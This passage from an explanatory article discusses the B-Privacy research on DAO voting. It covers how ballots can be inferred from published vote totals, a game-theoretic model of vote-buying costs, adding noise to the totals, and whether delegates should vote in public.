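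The paper describes two attacks that work on more realistic balances. Suppose a DAO has five voters with public balances: Ann has 30 votes, Ben 26, Cleo 21, Dan 14 and Eve 9. The DAO keeps the ballots secret and publishes only the totals.

If the result is 86 to 14 in favor, Ann, Ben and Cleo each have too many votes to be on the losing side, so all three voted yes. Subtracting their 77 votes leaves 9 in favor and 14 against. Dan has 14 votes, too many to be among the remaining 9 in favor, so he voted no, and Eve voted yes. The researchers call this a whale attack. Each round subtracts the votes of anyone who has too many to be on one side, and the smaller totals that remain may reveal how others voted.

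If the result is 53 to 47, the whale attack fails because nobody has more than 47 votes. But Ben and Cleo are the only group whose votes add up to exactly 47, so they must have voted no and the others yes. This is a subset-sum attack. It works even better on real balances, which typically have 18 decimal places, because two different groups of voters almost never have the same total.

Checking every possible division of the voters is hard, since 45 voters can divide into two sides in about 35 trillion ways. The researchers instead split the voters into two halves, listed the few million totals that each half could produce, and searched for a pair that added up to the published result. An ordinary computer can do this for up to about 45 voters.

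The researchers tested the attacks on 3,844 proposals that 31 DAOs put to a vote on Snapshot between September 2020 and February 2025. The ballots were public, so the researchers could infer them from the totals as if they were secret, then check the results against the actual votes. The attacks revealed at least one voter's choice on 3,118 proposals (81.0%) and every voter's choice on 1,122 (29.2%). Where they revealed any choices, they exposed an average of 41.6% of the ballots but 85.1% of the voting weight, because the largest voters' choices are the easiest to infer.

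Small votes had almost no secrecy. On proposals with 45 or fewer voters, the attack recovered every ballot in 791 of 878 cases, and it missed ballots in the other 87 only because people with identical balances had voted differently. In larger votes, the distribution of tokens affected secrecy more than the number of voters did. Arbitrum had about ten times as many voters per proposal as Aavegotchi, a DAO built around a game, but on votes with margins above 90%, the whale attack exposed 88.0% of the voting weight at Arbitrum and 38.1% at Aavegotchi.

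The attacks reveal how accounts voted but not who owns them. A vote buyer needs only an address, though, as DL News pointed out in *DAO whales an obstacle to voting privacy, Cornell researchers say*. The attacks require a list of the voters and their balances, which most blockchains make public.

The cryptocurrency Zcash is an exception because its "shielded" accounts hide their balances. Valar Group and Project Tachyon's *NU7 Coinholder Vote* (2026) announced a vote on the contents of the currency's next upgrade. The vote was to begin on August 25 and run for about 20 days on a separate blockchain for shielded wallets. If balances stay hidden there, a buyer can't compare them with the totals to infer how people voted. She also has less to gain than at most DAOs, because polls on upgrades are advisory, according to Shielded Labs' *Governance Overview*. But coinholders decide which projects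 receive grants from a program funded by 12% of Zcash's block rewards, so bribery could be profitable in those votes.

### The bribery game

A leaked ballot helps a buyer only if it lowers the price of a vote. To measure this, *B-Privacy* defines a game between one buyer, who wants a proposal to pass, and a group of voters with different numbers of votes. Each voter has a private value U, the amount by which they prefer the proposal to fail. The buyer and the other voters know roughly what U is likely to be, but not the exact figure. The game has three steps:

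1. The buyer promises each voter a bribe, b, and states when she will pay it. Her conditions can depend only on what the DAO publishes.
2. Everyone votes at the same time, choosing whatever leaves them better off on average.
3. The DAO publishes the result, and the buyer pays the bribes whose conditions the result meets.

Two quantities decide whether a voter sells. The first is pivotality, Δ, which is how much a no vote raises the chance that the proposal fails:

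Δ = Pr(no wins if I vote no) − Pr(no wins if I vote yes)

The other is the bribe margin, α, which is how much a yes vote raises the chance of being paid:

α = Pr(I am paid if I vote yes) − Pr(I am paid if I vote no)

The voter's expected payoffs are

- from voting yes: U × Pr(no wins if I vote yes) + b × Pr(I am paid if I vote yes)
- from voting no: U × Pr(no wins if I vote no) + b × Pr(I am paid if I vote no)

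Subtracting the first from the second leaves ΔU − αb. Selling the vote costs ΔU on average and brings in an extra αb, so the voter sells if ΔU ≤ αb, or

U ≤ αb ÷ Δ

The lowest bribe that works is therefore ΔU ÷ α. A buyer can pay less when the voter is unlikely to decide the result, but must pay more when the buyer cannot tell how that person voted.

Suppose 20 people each have about 5% of the votes. One of them would lose $1,000 if the proposal passed and thinks each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. That person has about a 17.6% chance of deciding the result, so Δ = 0.176. If ballots are public, the buyer can pay only if the person votes yes, so α = 1 and the vote costs 0.176 × $1,000 = $176.

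If the DAO publishes only the winner, the best the buyer can do is promise payment if the proposal passes. A yes vote raises the chance of passage by 17.6 percentage points, so α is also 0.176. The two probabilities cancel, as in Dal Bó's model, and the price rises to the full $1,000.

The effect of publishing exact totals depends on the balances. If the 20 balances all differ in their decimals, a subset-sum attack reveals every ballot and the price is $176 again. If the balances are identical, the totals show only how many people voted yes. The paper proves that the buyer does best by paying whenever the published result is more likely if the voter complied than if they did not. With identical balances, that means paying when the yes total is high, which depends mostly on the other 19 voters. The bribe margin is again 0.176, and the price is $1,000. In this model, publishing exact totals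 often makes votes cheaper in a DAO with uneven balances, but it need not do so in an ordinary election, where every vote has equal weight.

### Blurring the totals

The researchers considered the turnout and the margin essential to trust in the result, and publishing only the winner would hide both. As a compromise, they add random noise to the totals. In their main tests, the published figure differed from the true one by at most 10% of the total voting weight 95% of the time.

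Noise can make the losing side appear to win. For example, a shift of 0.2 points reverses a result of 49.9% to 50.1%. The DAO therefore announces the true winner alongside the noisy totals, even when the two seem to disagree. The 53–47 vote among the five holders might be published as "yes won, 48.8 to 51.2". No group of voters adds up to those figures, so the subset-sum attack fails.

The whale attack still works on the largest voters. If the 86–14 vote appears as 84.5 to 15.5, a buyer can be at least 95% sure that the true no total was below 25.5. Ann has 30 votes and Ben has 26, so both almost certainly voted yes. The buyer can no longer rule out a no vote from Cleo, Dan or Eve this way.

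The researchers proved an upper limit on how well a buyer can target bribes when the DAO blurs its totals:

α ≤ Δ + (1 − Δ) × S

If a vote decides the result, which happens with probability Δ, the buyer can infer it from the announced winner. Otherwise the buyer has only the noisy totals, and S measures how well they distinguish a yes from a no by that voter. With the amount of noise in the main tests, S is about 1.5% for a voter with 0.1% of the votes, 53% for one with 5%, and 95% for one with 20%. Noise therefore protects small holders far better than large ones. For the holder with 5% of the votes and $1,000 at stake, the options compare as follows.

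| What the DAO publishes | Bribe margin α | Lowest bribe that works |
|---|---|---|
| Every ballot | 1 | $176 |
| Exact totals, when all balances differ | 1 | $176 |
| Blurred totals and the true winner | At most 0.61 | At least $289 |
| Exact totals, when all balances are equal | 0.176 | $1,000 |
| Only the winner | 0.176 | $1,000 |

To estimate the effect on real votes, the preprint of *B-Privacy* simulated bribery on 3,582 yes-or-no proposals from 30 DAOs. The buyer wanted a 90% chance of reversing the actual result. Nobody knows how strongly the voters cared, so the simulation drew their preferences at random, with each voter about 84% likely to prefer the side they had voted for.

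| Proposals | Rise in bribery cost with blurred totals | Rise with only the winner published |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,582 | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| The 649 where at least five voters would have to switch to change the result | 4.1 times | 14.2 times |

These are averages compared with public ballots. They imply that on the other 2,933 proposals, blurring multiplied the cost by only about 1.2, and publishing only the winner about doubled it. Changing a result took an average of 13 or more voters in only four DAOs: Proof of Humanity, Shell Protocol, Beanstalk and Aavegotchi. In all the others it took fewer than six. The gains from adding noise leveled off at around the 10% setting.

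Secrecy fails when one person has a majority, because the result reveals that person's vote. At Balancer, an exchange, a single voter had more than half the weight on almost every yes-or-no proposal. In the earlier example of a holder with 600,000 of a million tokens, Δ and α are both 1, and the price is $600,000 with or without secrecy, because public voting does not lower it. The model does not imply DL News's description of whales as relatively easy to bribe.

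The conference version of *B-Privacy* reports a larger average effect from blurring, 3.5 times, over 2,503 proposals in 27 DAOs. It left out votes in which one holder had a majority, where the ratio is always 1. That explains only part of the difference, because adding about 1,100 of those votes back would reduce the average to about 2.4, still above 1.5. The conference version also used a different method to search for the buyer's cheapest plan, which probably explains some of the rest. The 3.5 figure covers most of the votes in which nobody had a majority, while the 4.1 figure covers only the 649 proposals, a minority of the data, on which at least five voters would have had to switch.

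### What the model leaves out

In the simulation, buyers did best by concentrating on whales. In an ApeCoin vote with 452 voters, the cheapest plan bribed only 29, even with public ballots. This seems to contradict Austgen and colleagues, who argued that small holders are cheaper to bribe per token. The results differ because the simulation draws every voter's preference, U, from the same range, whether the voter has a hundred tokens or a million.

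Token holders usually lose more from a harmful proposal the more tokens they hold. A holder with 1% of the votes is roughly ten times as likely to decide a close result as one with 0.1%. If both would lose the same amount, the larger holder charges about ten times as much for ten times the votes, so the price per vote is the same. If the larger holder would also lose ten times as much, the price is about a hundred times higher, or ten times as much per vote. A buyer would then prefer small holders, whom secrecy protects best, so the simulation may underestimate how much secrecy raises the cost of bribery in DAOs where small holders have enough votes to matter.

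B-privacy may also understate the benefit of secrecy because it measures cost by adding up the bribes that the buyer promises, including any that never fall due. Most of Dal Bó's decisive-vote bribes never fall due, and a buyer who cannot see individual ballots can no longer use them.

The model assumes that everyone takes part and allows only yes-or-no votes, so it does not cover elections like Arbitrum's committee election, which had 12 candidates. The researchers expect their results to hold broadly for votes with more options, but have not shown it. Assuming full participation is a more serious simplification, because most token holders do not vote. Hidden ballots do not necessarily hide who voted, and the attacks on exact totals assume that the buyer knows this. She could pay opponents not to vote and then check that they stayed away, as parties in New York did after the state adopted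 the secret ballot. Adding noise to the totals or publishing only the winner would not prevent this.

The strongest assumption is that the voting system is already coercion-resistant, so that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. Permanent encryption does not guarantee this, because in the simplest designs a voter can save the random number used to encrypt the ballot and give it to the buyer as proof. Dark DAOs are a harder problem, because their software controls the seller's key and casts the vote itself. The buyer's α is then 1 regardless of what the DAO publishes, and the price of the example vote returns to $176, plus any amount the seller charges for the risk of using the software.

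The conference version suggests computing the noise from cryptographic commitments, so that whoever counts the votes cannot manipulate the result by choosing the noise. But anyone who sees the exact totals before the noise is added could still sell them to a vote buyer.

### Open votes for delegates

Many DAO members value public voting for other reasons. PSE gave the example of a holder who does not understand a technical proposal and looks at how a trusted developer voted. Leaders also use public votes to rally support. The most serious objection to secret ballots is that a delegate can endorse one side in public and vote for the other, and the people whose tokens they use will never know.

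PSE suggested letting holders keep their choice of delegate secret while making delegates vote in public, as most elected representatives do. This matches Dal Bó's explanation for secret elections and public legislatures. The proposal solves the accountability problem, but the large delegates who control most of the votes at a DAO such as Arbitrum would still vote in public.

Whether public voting makes bribery easier depends on what delegates have to lose. Suppose a delegate votes with 10 million tokens but owns only 50,000, and a harmful proposal would lower the token's price by $1. The delegate would lose $50,000 if it passed. With a 20% chance of deciding the result, the delegate would sell a public vote for $10,000, compared with $50,000 if the DAO published only the winner. But publicly supporting a harmful proposal also damages the delegate's reputation. If the lost income and standing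 are worth more than $40,000 to the delegate, public voting makes the bribe more expensive than secrecy does. If they are worth less, secrecy protects the DAO better, though a delegate this large might be easy to identify from the vote totals.

PSE's list of features for private voting includes a middle option, in which delegates reveal their votes only to the people who delegated to them. In a permissionless DAO, a buyer could join that group by delegating a single token.

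Keeping holders' votes secret but delegates' votes public has a similar weakness. If receiving any delegation makes someone's votes public, a small holder who wants to sell their vote can ask the buyer to delegate one token to them. The DAO would then publish the holder's votes, giving the buyer the proof that secrecy was supposed to withhold. A minimum size for public delegates would prevent small holders from doing this, but not large ones.

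Holders can also sell their votes by delegating them to the buyer. The buyer can confirm the sale by watching her own voting power rise, even if the DAO keeps everyone's choice of delegate secret. LobbyFi collects votes through delegation, so a secret ballot for holders would not stop it from collecting them. If delegates had to vote in public, LobbyFi's customers could also check every vote they bought without waiting for a shielded poll to close.
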